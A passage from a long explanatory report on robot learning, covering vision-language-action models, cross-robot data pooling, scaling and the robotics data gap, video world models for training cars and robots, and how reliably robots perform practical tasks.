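The last row includes requests to move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift and a banana to the sum of two plus one, tasks no one had demonstrated to the robot.

RT-2 was also more than 1,500 times the size of RT-1, but size contributed to the gain only in combination with web data. In another of the team's experiments, a model with 5 billion parameters that learned from robot data alone averaged only 9% in unfamiliar conditions, while one of the same size that had also learned from the web averaged 44%.

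The team found that web data gave the robot new ways to use the motions in its demonstrations, but no new motions. RT-2 did badly at holding things by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding. In one test the robot reached the right pen and pushed it, and the pen rolled off the table. Premise 2 held for recognizing objects and understanding requests, but not for handling unfamiliar things.

### Pooling data from many robots

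Recordings from other robots might supply new motions if the web can't. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 existing data sets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, although most of the skills were forms of picking up and putting down.

Robots differ in their arms, cameras and controls, and the team did little to standardize the data across them. They chose one camera view from each data set and described every action as seven numbers for the gripper's movement. The same seven numbers could still make two robots move quite differently, so the model had to infer from the image which robot it was controlling.

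Open X-Embodiment retrained RT-1 and RT-2 on data from nine robot arms and ran 3,600 trials on six robots. In laboratories with little data, the retrained RT-1 beat the laboratory's original method in four cases out of five, and its average success rate was 50% higher. On Google's robot, which had plenty of data, RT-1's success rate fell from 92% to 73% after retraining. The much larger RT-2 held steady at 91%, which suggests that the smaller model had too little capacity to learn from so many robots.

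One test used skills that another robot, the WidowX, had demonstrated but Google's robot had not. RT-2 completed 27.3% of these tasks when it had learned only from Google's robot, and 75.8% when it had learned from all nine robots. When the team removed the WidowX data, the figure fell to 42.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on that data.

This is real transfer of physical skill, which web data had not provided, but some robot still had to demonstrate each skill. The team did not test the model on any robot missing from the training data. The extra recordings did not improve RT-2's score with unfamiliar objects and rooms, which was 62% before and 61% after.

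### Faster and smoother control

A robot that receives three commands a second can move a can across a table but can't fold a shirt, because the cloth shifts while the model is still generating the numbers for the next command. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, designed a model called π0 to fix this. The paper *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes two main changes.

The first was to use a much smaller vision-language model, with 3 billion parameters, as the backbone, which interprets images and instructions. They attached a new 300-million-parameter network, the action expert, which handles only the robot's joints and movements. They kept the backbone small for speed, whereas *ScaleVLA* (2026) attaches an action network to backbones of up to 552 billion parameters.

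The second was to stop writing movements as text. π0 produces a chunk of 50 actions at once, as continuous numbers rather than bins, by a method called flow matching. During training, the team mixed real movements with random noise, and the action expert learned which way to adjust the mixture to recover the movement. To control a robot, it starts with 50 actions of pure noise and adjusts them in ten small steps:

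new actions = old actions + 0.1 × predicted adjustment.

Flow matching also works when there is more than one good answer. For example, a person might reach around a cup on the left or on the right. A network that averaged the two paths would knock the cup over, whereas flow matching tends to produce one of them.

A chunk takes about 73 milliseconds to compute on a good graphics card and contains one second of movement for a robot that carries out 50 actions a second. RT-2's largest model would need between 17 and 50 seconds to generate 50 commands. However, a robot using chunks acts on an old image until the next chunk arrives, so it can be slow to react when something slips.

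π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of demonstrations on seven types of robot, plus the Open X-Embodiment data. The team trained it in two stages, as developers do with language models. The first stage used large amounts of uneven data, and the second used a smaller set of careful demonstrations of a particular job, such as folding laundry. They explain that careful demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a robot that learned only from them would not know how to recover from one. This matters a great deal for long jobs, as the dishwasher example showed.

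The company's next model, π0.5, followed in April 2025 and was designed to work in homes that were not in its training data. It first writes the next subtask in words and then produces the movements, so a single model does what SayCan and RT-2 did separately. A later version, π*0.6, also learned from the robots' own attempts at a task.

### A careful test of pretraining

Most of these results come from teams testing their own designs, often with few attempts at each task. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Toyota Research Institute set out to properly measure the benefit of training a policy on many robot tasks before specializing it in one. It calls such policies "large behavior models". The study therefore concerns transfer between physical tasks, where RT-2 was weakest.

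The team pretrained its models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including demonstrations of more than 500 tasks of its own. It then trained each model further on a single task and compared it with a policy trained only on the same demonstrations of that task. The comparison covered 1,800 real trials and about 47,000 simulated ones. Staff ran the real trials in random order without knowing which policy was controlling the robot.

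Each policy had 50 attempts at each real task in each condition. If two policies each succeed about half the time, luck alone can produce a difference of nearly 20 percentage points over 50 attempts each, or about 44 points over ten attempts each. Many apparent improvements in robotics could therefore be due to luck.

Across all tasks, the pretrained policies did better than the single-task policies. Their advantage was modest under normal conditions, where they did clearly better on 3 of 16 simulated tasks included in pretraining. When the team changed the conditions, the pretrained policies did clearly better on 10 of the 16. They also learned new tasks from fewer demonstrations, and the benefit grew with the amount and variety of pretraining data. The new tasks included hard ones, such as coring an apple and fitting a brake disc to a bicycle.

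Without extra training on the task, the pretrained model was about as good as the single-task policy in simulation and worse on real robots under normal conditions. The team later found a data-processing error that may have lowered its performance. The extra training could also go wrong. On one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the robot did not leave its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts.

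These results support a weaker form of premise 2. Training a robot on many physical tasks makes a new task easier for it to learn and its performance less sensitive to small changes, but someone still has to demonstrate the new task.

### More data, better robots?

Language models improved predictably as developers added data and computing power, so developers could plan years ahead. Several companies now hope robots will improve the same way.

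Generalist, an American start-up, makes the strongest claims. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the company argues that earlier robot models drew knowledge from the web, but that nobody had worked out how to make physical skill itself improve steadily with more data. It tried to solve this with GEN-0. GEN-1 followed in April 2026, five months later according to SiliconANGLE's *Generalist releases highly capable GEN-1 robotic intelligence AI foundation model* (2026).

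Generalist reports that GEN-1 succeeds 99% of the time on tasks where earlier models reached 64%, works about three times as fast as the best alternatives, and needs only one hour of robot data for each task. It limits the claim to "simple physical tasks" and accepts that GEN-1 can't do everything. Even at 99%, a robot that packs one phone a minute makes a mistake about every 100 minutes, which is fine if a person is nearby but expensive otherwise. The true failure rate could also be higher if the test was small, since one failure in 100 attempts is compatible with a rate of up to about 5%.

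The next model, GEN-1.5, can copy a short task from a single example without retraining, according to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*. Language models do something similar when a user includes an example in the prompt. The company reports that GEN-1.5 succeeds this way 59% of the time across ten tasks, and 83% of the time after brief training on five minutes of data per task. A 59% success rate is too low for most work, but the result, if it holds up, would ease one of the main limits on transfer so far, the need for many demonstrations of every new task.

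Other developers have also found that more data helps, although they too were testing their own models. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success on 25 tasks rose throughout as pretraining data increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and the trend was similar on three different robots. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LAPT-Scale* that the success rate of real robots rose from 63.3% to 85.0% as annotated video of people increased from 1,000 to 5,000 hours.

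In the second result, failures fell from 36.7% to 15% with five times as much video. At that rate, each further tenfold cut in failures would take roughly 63 times as much video, so the robots would reach 99% reliability at around 650,000 hours and 99.9% at around 41 million. Two points are far too few to establish a trend, and Generalist's 99% with about half a million hours may be close only by coincidence, since the tasks and data are different. Still, the calculation shows how more data can keep helping even as each tenfold cut takes far more of it than the last.

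*The Curse of Precision* (2026) points out that most scaling studies have looked at breadth, meaning how well a robot copes with new objects, places and tasks. Researchers still don't know how precision and reliability improve with more data. A robot could become competent at thousands of tasks long before it can do any of them reliably.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The main objection is that robots will never have as much data as language models had. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, quantified this gap in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025). The paper appeared in *Science Robotics* alongside a debate on whether data will solve robotics at all.

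Goldberg explains the estimate in *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*. He converts the words and images used to train a large vision-language model into time, using commonly accepted rates. *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap*, by Van der Hoeven, describes the result as the time a person would need to read the text.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose a model learns from 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 45 billion minutes, which is roughly 86,000 years without sleep, or about 257,000 years at eight hours a day. The estimate could be off by a factor of a few, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

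In another talk, Goldberg describes the gap as a factor of 100,000. The two versions are consistent if robots have about one year of data, roughly what π0 had. Several data sets are now much larger than that.

| Data | Hours | Years of nonstop recording | How many times larger 100,000 years is |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (2024) | 10,000 | 1.1 | 88,000 |
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) | 20,000 | 2.3 | 44,000 |
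| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) | over 100,000 | 11 | 8,800 |
| Ambi Robotics' parcel sorters | 200,000 | 23 | 4,400 |
| GEN-1 (2026) | over 500,000 | 57 | 1,750 |

By this measure, the largest data set grew about fiftyfold between October 2024 and April 2026. The comparison slightly favors the newer data sets, because π0's hours come from robots while many of GEN-1's come from people.

The gap's name also misleadingly suggests a delay. If 440,000 people recorded their work full time, they would produce 100,000 years of data in about one year. At $20 an hour, their wages would total about $17.5 billion, which large technology companies could afford if they were confident that the data would work.

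Robots may not need the same number of hours. They may need fewer, because they can start from models that have already learned about objects and language. RT-2's results show how much this helps. Or they may need more, because an hour of robot data usually contains much less variety than an hour of reading. A million hours in the same ten kitchens would not teach a robot much about other kitchens. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) notes that teleoperation is expensive and tends to cover only a narrow range of places and tasks.

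### Four ways to get more data

Data factories are the most direct way to collect robot training data. AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, has operators control robots remotely in rooms that imitate homes, shops and workplaces. The recordings capture exactly how the robot's own joints moved, so a policy can learn from them without conversion. But each hour of data takes an hour of robot and operator time, and the company has to build every new setting.

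Another approach is to collect training data from people wearing sensors instead of from robots. GEN-1 learned mostly from workers with cheap wearable devices, according to RoboHorizon's *Generalist's GEN-1 Brain Hits 99% Success, 3x Speed* (2026). Wearers can work at normal speed in real workplaces and make the small corrections that someone operating a robot often misses. This partly answers Brooks's complaint that humanoid companies collect the wrong data, although the devices record touch only if they have sensors for it. The robot's hand must also be similar enough to a human hand for the robot to use the data.

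Ordinary video of people is even cheaper, but it doesn't come with a record of the movements. Xiang and colleagues trained a network to represent the change from each video frame to the next as a compact code, which takes the place of the missing action. They used 23,300 hours of video from head height or similar viewpoints. A policy then learns to predict the codes, and it learns from a smaller amount of robot data which joint movements they correspond to.

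Physical Intelligence has also added first-person human video to π0.5. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) reports that, with more varied data, the model began to learn features common to actions with the same purpose. This is encouraging because a human hand and a robot gripper rarely make the same movement for the same task. But video doesn't record force. Two clips of someone opening a jar can look identical when one lid is loose and the other is stuck. In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, a 2026 interview by Goldberg and Euchner, Goldberg names friction and touch among the reasons robots have so little good data. Synthetic video has the same problem unless the model generating it gets the physics right.

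Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots at work. Engineers would start with conventional methods, which his title refers to, and make a robot reliable at one job. Customers would pay for the work, and the robot would record data as it went. Ambi Robotics, the company he is affiliated with, has done this with machines that sort parcels. Goldberg reports 200,000 hours of data from 100 million parcels.

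Tesla's customers supply data by driving, but nobody will keep a humanoid in the kitchen for years just to collect data, and teleoperating one costs money. A robot that can already do one paid job avoids both problems.

Data collected this way lacks variety. Ambi's figures imply about 500 packages an hour, so its robots have repeated much the same action 100 million times. Goldberg says this approach closes the gap for "a practical subclass of robot skills". A company that wanted to build a general robot this way would need to find many such jobs, and each would have to pay for itself before the robot was general.

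## Video-generating models that train cars and robots

Recording real work is slow even when customers pay for it, so developers would like robots to practise in simulation. In a conventional simulator, engineers specify the shapes of objects and the equations for their motion, and a policy learns by trial and reward, with thousands of virtual attempts running at once. This works well for walking and acrobatics, and sometimes for heavier work. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a 60-kilogram four-legged robot with an arm on its back that learned in simulation to lift, throw and drag objects and could then do so in reality.

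The main obstacle is the simulation-to-reality gap, the loss of performance when a robot uses a skill in the real world that it learned in simulation. A real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, and real motors respond late. Engineers narrow the gap by randomly varying friction, weight and delay during training, so that the policy can't depend on one exact value. The roboticist Hod Lipson explains to Columbia Engineering that a more realistic simulator makes the move to reality easier. However, a good simulator takes a lot of work to build.

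Jim Fan, director of robotics at NVIDIA, calls one result of this gap the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot can perfect a routine in simulation and then perform it like a blindfolded gymnast. According to the Hindustan Times, the performance is impressive until the robot meets an unexpected kerb, wall or small child, and then it falls because it can't adapt. Engineers can add random kerbs to the simulator, but they have to think of each hazard first. Many now hope to avoid this by training a model on video to act as the simulator.

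### How a video generator becomes a world model

A video generator learns to continue a scene. Given a few frames and perhaps a description, it produces plausible next frames. A robot can't practise in such a video, because nothing the robot does changes what happens next. Developers therefore train the generator further on recordings that pair the video with actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel or the movement of a gripper. It then estimates

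P(next frames | past frames, action),

which makes it a world model, a model that predicts what a scene will look like after a given action. A controller (the driving software of a car or the policy of a robot) can now act inside the prediction. It receives a generated frame and chooses an action, the world model generates the next frame, and the cycle repeats.

Video recorded with actions is scarce, but a world model can learn much of what it needs from video alone. NVIDIA's DreamDojo was first trained on 44,000 hours of first-person video of people, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*. It used codes inferred from the changes between frames in place of recorded actions, much as Xiang and colleagues did. Further training on one robot then adapted the model to that robot's motors. One version of DreamDojo generates ten frames a second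 and stays stable for over a minute.

Some world models don't generate images. *World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes generative models, which reconstruct a scene in detail, from predictive models, which produce only a compact numerical summary of what comes next. The summary can include the path of a falling cup and omit the pattern on the wallpaper.

Developers use world models to test a controller, to make extra training data, and to choose actions by predicting their results. Sometimes one model serves both cars and robots. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei*, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 can generate near-misses in traffic and awkward arrangements of goods in a warehouse, and robot developers can build on it to produce movements for a robot's joints. This supports premise 2, that the fields share their unsolved problems, although a shared tool may not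 succeed in both.

### Testing a car in generated traffic

In February, Waymo (2026) announced a world model based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates scenes a user can move through. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it could depict things that Waymo's cars had never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant. Waymo trained it further to generate laser readings as well as camera images. Engineers can control a scene by steering the car, rearranging the roads and traffic, or asking in words for snow or darkness.

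They can also replay a real drive with one decision changed. For example, they can see what might have happened if a car that gave way at a junction had kept going. Older methods rebuild a scene from what the cameras recorded, and the image degrades when the new route strays too far from the original. Waymo's model fills in whatever the cameras missed. The result looks consistent, but it is still a guess, including about how the other drivers would have reacted.

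This matters if the company wants to use simulation as evidence of safety. The overall crash rate is found by multiplying how often each kind of situation occurs by the chance that the car crashes in it, then adding up the results. If a car meets a vehicle on the wrong side of the road once every 5 million miles, the nearly 200 million driverless miles Waymo had driven by February would include about 40 such encounters. A world model can generate thousands of variations of this encounter and estimate how often the car crashes, but only real driving can show how often the encounter occurs. If generated drivers swerve out of the way more readily than real ones, the estimate will be too low.

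Waymo expects the model to help it expand to more markets, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). Waymo's announcement includes many striking scenes but no comparison of the car's performance with and without them.

### Making extra training data for a robot

The robot experiments do include such comparisons. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, used a video generator to produce training data in four steps:

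1. They trained the generator further on recordings of a teleoperated robot, so that it learned how that robot's body moves.
2. They gave it a photograph of a starting scene and an instruction, and it generated a video of the robot carrying out the instruction.
3. A second network, the inverse dynamics model, looked at pairs of frames and inferred which movements would lead from one to the other.
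4. They trained a policy on the generated videos and the inferred movements.

For tasks that people had already demonstrated, the team mixed generated examples with a few real ones, usually 10 to 13 per task.

| Robot | Real examples only | With generated examples |
|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, 4 tasks | 37% | 46.4% |
| Franka arm, 3 tasks | 23% | 37% |
| SO-100, a low-cost arm, 2 tasks | 21% | 45.5% |

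In a more surprising test, the team tried tasks that nobody had demonstrated. They had 2,884 recordings of the humanoid picking things up and putting them down, all from one laboratory. They generated 50 videos for each of 14 new behaviours, such as opening a laptop, and trained policies on those videos alone. The average score rose from 11.2% to 43.2%. In rooms new to the robot, it rose from 0% to 28.5%.

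RT-2 had gained no new motions from text and still images, so these results suggest that video contains some of the physical knowledge that those sources lack. But the new motions were fairly crude. The robot scored 95% at watering flowers and 90% at hitting a keyboard, but only 10% at closing a lunchbox and 15% at lighting a candle. The scores include partial credit, so a robot that picked up the bottle but poured nothing got half marks for pouring water.

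Generating one set of 240,000 examples occupied 1,500 graphics cards for 54 hours, or about 20 minutes of one card's time per example. This was still far quicker than teleoperation, since a single operator recording one example a minute without a break would need 167 days.

### Choosing actions by imagining their results

A robot can also use a world model while it works. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Meta. The team first trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of the video and having the model predict a summary of them. The team then trained a network on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video to predict how the summary would change after a given movement. The robot recordings included failed attempts and had no task labels.

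To make the arm do something, the team shows it a photograph of the goal. The software samples 800 possible movements, predicts the summary that would follow each one, and measures how far each prediction is from the summary of the goal. It then samples again around the best candidates. After ten rounds, the arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. In symbols, the software looks for the action a that minimizes

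|predicted summary after a − summary of the goal|.

The team tested the system in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, an older robot model that imitates demonstrations directly.

| Task | Octo | Meta's world model |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
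| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

For the longer pick-and-place tasks, the team gave the robot photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal, so a person had already worked out the order of the steps. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

Each action took 16 seconds to choose, so moving one cup in 18 actions took almost five minutes. Planning with an earlier version of NVIDIA's Cosmos, which generates full video, took four minutes per action, even though the software considered only a tenth as many candidates. With Cosmos, the robot never completed the pick-and-place task.

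Ye, Ge and colleagues avoid the search in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). Their model, NVIDIA's DreamZero, generates one short video of the task going well, together with the movements that would produce it. While the robot makes those movements, which last at most 1.6 seconds, the model prepares the next set. DreamZero started as a 14-billion-parameter video generator and learned from about 500 hours of teleoperation in 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants.

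The team tested DreamZero in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. The competing models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6, had been trained on thousands of hours of other robot data before they were trained on the same data as DreamZero.

| Test | Best rival | DreamZero |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, AgiBot robot (partial credit) | 27.4% | 62.2% |
| New tasks, AgiBot robot (partial credit) | 16.3% | 39.5% |
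| New tasks, Franka arm (partial credit) | 33% | 49% |
| New tasks, Franka arm (fully completed) | 12.5% | 22.5% |

Versions of the rivals that started from vision-language models, with no earlier robot training, scored under 1% on the AgiBot robot's new tasks. This is the study's closest test of performance without the knowledge gained from video, and the effect is large. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because each model made only 40 attempts. DreamZero completed nine and the best rival five, a difference that could easily be luck.

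DreamZero could also learn from video that came with no record of movements. After the team added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks, its score on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%, though the margins of error are wide enough that this gain, too, could be luck.

### Where the predictions fail

Contact is difficult to predict from images because a tiny change in position can produce a large change in force. Suppose an image 640 pixels wide spans a one-metre table, so each pixel covers about 1.6 millimetres. If a robot pushes against a stiff part whose resistance rises by 20 newtons per millimetre, a one-pixel error changes the force by about 31 newtons, roughly the weight of a three-kilogram bag. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that DreamZero is weak at tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key.

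Robots may need less information about force than this suggests. The designer of a set of household challenges told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*) that he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after learning from more demonstrations. But in *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) put the average reliability across the company's challenge tasks at about 52%. They also found no demonstration that the robot could use a key in other locks, so cameras may not be enough for learning to open locks in general.

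Conventional simulators have an advantage here because they calculate forces explicitly. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Vedder expects progress to come from large-scale imitation, followed by trial and reward in conventional simulations built from real scenes. NVIDIA, which sells the chips for both video models and conventional simulators, is pursuing both. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes researchers using simulation to teach robots to align gears and connect cables. It also describes GRAIL, a project that uses world models to create scenes for a simulator. Such a combination could use video models to vary the scenes while still calculating contact forces from equations.

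Errors also accumulate, because a world model builds each prediction on the last. If it places a cup one millimetre out of position and each further prediction makes the error 10% larger, the cup is 2.6 millimetres out after ten predictions and about 12 centimetres out after 50, which is five seconds at ten frames a second. DreamZero limits the error by replacing its generated frames with real camera frames after each set of movements. This requires a real robot, so a controller trained or tested entirely inside a world model gets no such correction. Waymo acknowledges that longer scenes are harder to keep stable.

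World models are also unreliable outside their training data, where a wrong prediction may look as convincing as a right one. In DreamGen's tests, by one automatic judge's count, the video generator used for most of the robot experiments followed none of the instructions for new behaviours before the team trained it on recordings of the robot, and 72% afterwards. Searching for the best action can make the problem worse, since the software favours any action whose result the model wrongly predicts to be good. Meta's team limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the training data.

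World models therefore only partly help agile robots that can't see their surroundings. A model trained on many videos of kerbs can add kerbs to a robot's training without an engineer listing them. But if those videos rarely show a robot tripping, the model may generate video of a robot gliding over the kerb, and the policy will learn that kerbs are harmless.

### Improving physical skill at the speed of software

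For robots' physical skills to improve as fast as software, developers would need to improve a robot by adding computing power, without waiting for people to record more demonstrations. They would also need tests inside a world model to predict how the robot will perform in reality. Otherwise they would have to try each new version on real robots, which can't run faster than real time.

Some evidence suggests that more computing power helps. In DreamGen's experiments in a simulated kitchen, success kept rising as the team added generated examples, up to 333 times the number of original demonstrations. But each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of examples again, and a policy trained on generated examples alone succeeded only 20.6% of the time. DreamZero's score on simple tasks rose from 21% to 50% when the team replaced a 5-billion-parameter video generator with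 a 14-billion-parameter one. Most of its failures began with a mistake in the generated video, which the robot then carried out. Ye and colleagues conclude that better video generation would directly produce better robots, although two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend. If they are right, companies that improve video generators for other customers would also be improving robots, as expected under premise 4.

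The evidence on testing is thinner. Jang and colleagues scored eight video generators on whether their videos followed instructions and obeyed physics. Generators with higher scores tended to produce better policies, but the team evaluated those policies in the simulated kitchen, not on real robots.

Speed and cost still depend on hardware. DreamZero originally needed 5.7 seconds to compute each set of movements. Its developers cut this to 0.15 seconds, partly through better software, but the model still needs two of NVIDIA's data-centre processors. A robot would have to carry those processors or rely on a fast connection to them. Some rival models run about three times as fast on consumer graphics cards.

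All three robot systems also needed real recordings of a robot, and Jang and colleagues call doing without them an open question. Their results on new behaviours are an advance over RT-2, but even if we count partial credit as success, the robot failed 57% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to fail 57 times less often.

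## What humanoid and other robots do reliably

A robot that learns a new motion in a laboratory may still be useless in a warehouse or a home. Rivière and Denain rated how well robots perform 14 practical tasks, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, published the ratings on 10 February 2026. The ratings cover only robots that work without human control, which excludes most factory robots because they repeat a fixed script or follow a remote operator. Robots of any shape were eligible, and each rating reflects the robot that did the task best.

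### Fourteen tasks and five levels

They used four criteria: reliability, speed compared with a person, cost and operating limits (such as a two-hour battery), and transfer to new objects and places. They then put each task at one of five levels:

1. **Early research stage:** robots have done only fragments of the task, and essential abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings.
2. **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints, and are not close to real use.
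3. **Validated in lab:** robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings with reasonable reliability, so a company could consider using them.
4. **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, but only in a limited area or under limited conditions.
5. **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value, and meet the field's safety and quality standards.

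| Task | Domain | Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place items of varying weight and fragility | Industrial | Production | Over 99% reliability in warehouses |
| Navigate underwater | Navigation | Production | Several years of commercial inspections |
| Deliver food | Navigation | Pilot | Paying customers, but only in small zones |
| Transport a person through a large building | Navigation | Pilot | Wheelchairs at Narita Airport, perhaps on fixed routes |
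| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Industrial | Validated in lab | About 95% in a one-hour uncut video |
| Fold basic laundry | Household | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Household | Validated in lab | Every part of the job in unfamiliar homes, but often not at the first try |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Industrial | Significant limits | 100% with four rigid connectors in easy reach, at 27 seconds each |
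| Insert small objects precisely | Industrial | Significant limits | Keys, earphones and shoelaces, with no proof of transfer |
| Clean a kitchen | Household | Significant limits | Separate parts of the job, never a whole kitchen |
| Water plants | Household | Significant limits | The whole job, with water on the leaves and floor |
| Take out the rubbish | Household | Significant limits | Carrying a bag outside, but not closing it |
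| Assemble IKEA furniture | Industrial | Early research | Positioning one type of plank while a person drives the screws |
| Cook simple meals | Household | Early research | Grilling meat that people have already prepared |

Robots already do all three navigation tasks outside the laboratory, but only one of the eleven tasks that involve handling objects. Rivière and Denain explain that small errors matter less in navigation. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room without harm, but not when reaching for a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces, so skills learned in simulation carry over to reality more reliably.

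Warehouse picking does involve contact, but a company can arrange the warehouse around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks items from storage pods, works in an area without people, hardly moves around and calls for help when it can't handle something. Boston Dynamics' Stretch appears to unload boxes faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot.

Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can partly make up for this by working much longer. A robot that runs 20 hours a day can do as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift, even if it is two and a half times slower. The package sorter in the table, a humanoid made by the American company Figure, was about four times slower than a worker, so in 20 hours it would do what a worker does in about five.

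Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck. In most demonstrations, the robot has had extra training on one task in one place, and they advise against assuming that it could do the task anywhere else. This limitation is often acceptable in a factory but not in a home, where people don't want to retrain a robot after buying new pans. Physical Intelligence's robots have tidied homes that were not in their training data, but nobody had tested whether they could cope with smaller surprises, such as a nearly full dishwasher or dried food on a plate.

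The ratings depend heavily on how the task is worded. The cooking task, for example, is demanding because it requires a robot to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed, but the cable task gets a low rating because it requires working inside a cramped PC case. Robots may therefore already do paid work similar to a task with a low rating.

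### From 99.4% to 52%

The best reliability figures come from narrow tasks. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help and got 99.4% of them right. The company's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Napkins and towels are flat and nearly identical, which makes them much easier to fold than family laundry.

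Physical Intelligence tried a much more varied set of tasks. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson had published 15 household challenges, including those with the key and the peanut butter. He told Scientific American that he had expected the hardest to take a year or more, but the company completed 11 of the 15 within about three months. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%, or 72% if partial progress counts. Without partial progress, failures were about 80 times as common as in DYNA's napkin test.

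The comparison is a little unfair to Physical Intelligence, which collected less than nine hours of data for most tasks and did not do everything it could to raise the success rate. Still, Rivière and Denain estimate that a household robot could find a large market if it folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability, and 52% is far below that. Holson used to say home robots were at least 15 years away, and now thinks they are at least six. He warns that a different table, lighting or sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data.

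Success rates can be even lower in broader tests. Ticong (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks, citing Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of the field. Such averages depend as much on the choice of tasks as on the robots. A robot could fold towels almost perfectly and still fail at most other household jobs.

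### Paid work since February

Epoch's ratings predate both the general language models that began to control robots directly in September 2026 and several reports of robots in paid work. Two weeks after the ratings came out, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two companies that use its models. One company, Ultra, uses robots to pack online orders in customers' warehouses, and one of its robots worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy.

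If that figure is a share of working time, a remote operator had to take over for about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift. One operator could then look after up to 27 robots, if no two needed help at once. Remote help, which Waymo also uses, lets a company sell a robot's work long before the robot can work without it.

The other company, Weave, folds customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. The clothes include trousers and long-sleeved shirts in many sizes and fabrics, so they are harder to fold than DYNA's towels. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the model's pretraining data, remote staff had to step in half as often. Both companies are describing their own robots, but the result supports Goldberg's idea that paid work can supply the data for better robots.

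Humanoids have also started factory work. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, reports that AgiBot has placed groups of robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, while its rival Galbot supplies robots for unstaffed pharmacies. Counterpoint gives no success rates, so these cases are better evidence of demand than of reliability. According to Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, an earlier Figure robot handled more than 90,000 parts at a BMW factory and contributed to over 30,000 cars, which is only about three parts per car.

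In October, Figure tested whether its newest humanoid could tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels in unfamiliar homes. It sent the robot into 30 homes around San Francisco without first collecting data in any of them. Fox reports that the robot completed 56% of whole tasks. An otherwise identical system without the company's new pretraining completed 8%.

These are the company's own figures, but they are better evidence of transfer than most of what was available in February. They also show that household robots are still far from reliable. If failures are independent, the robot would finish three chores in a row only about 18% of the time. To succeed at a single chore 90% of the time, it would have to fail less than a quarter as often as it does now.

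A commercial robot also has to last. Wires that bend repeatedly eventually break, so Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends, according to the Hindustan Times. At ten bends a minute, that would be nearly four years of nonstop work. A short demonstration can't test for this kind of failure, however good the control software is.

### What people buy humanoids for

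Most humanoids are still used for entertainment, data collection or research rather than factory work or housework. Counterpoint Research estimates that those three uses accounted for more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Another 19% went to service and guidance, including in shops and pharmacies. Manufacturing took 13%, and warehouses and logistics 5%, which together come to about 4,000 of the roughly 22,000 robots shipped. By comparison, Amazon alone has more than a million robots, although most have little autonomy and few resemble a person.

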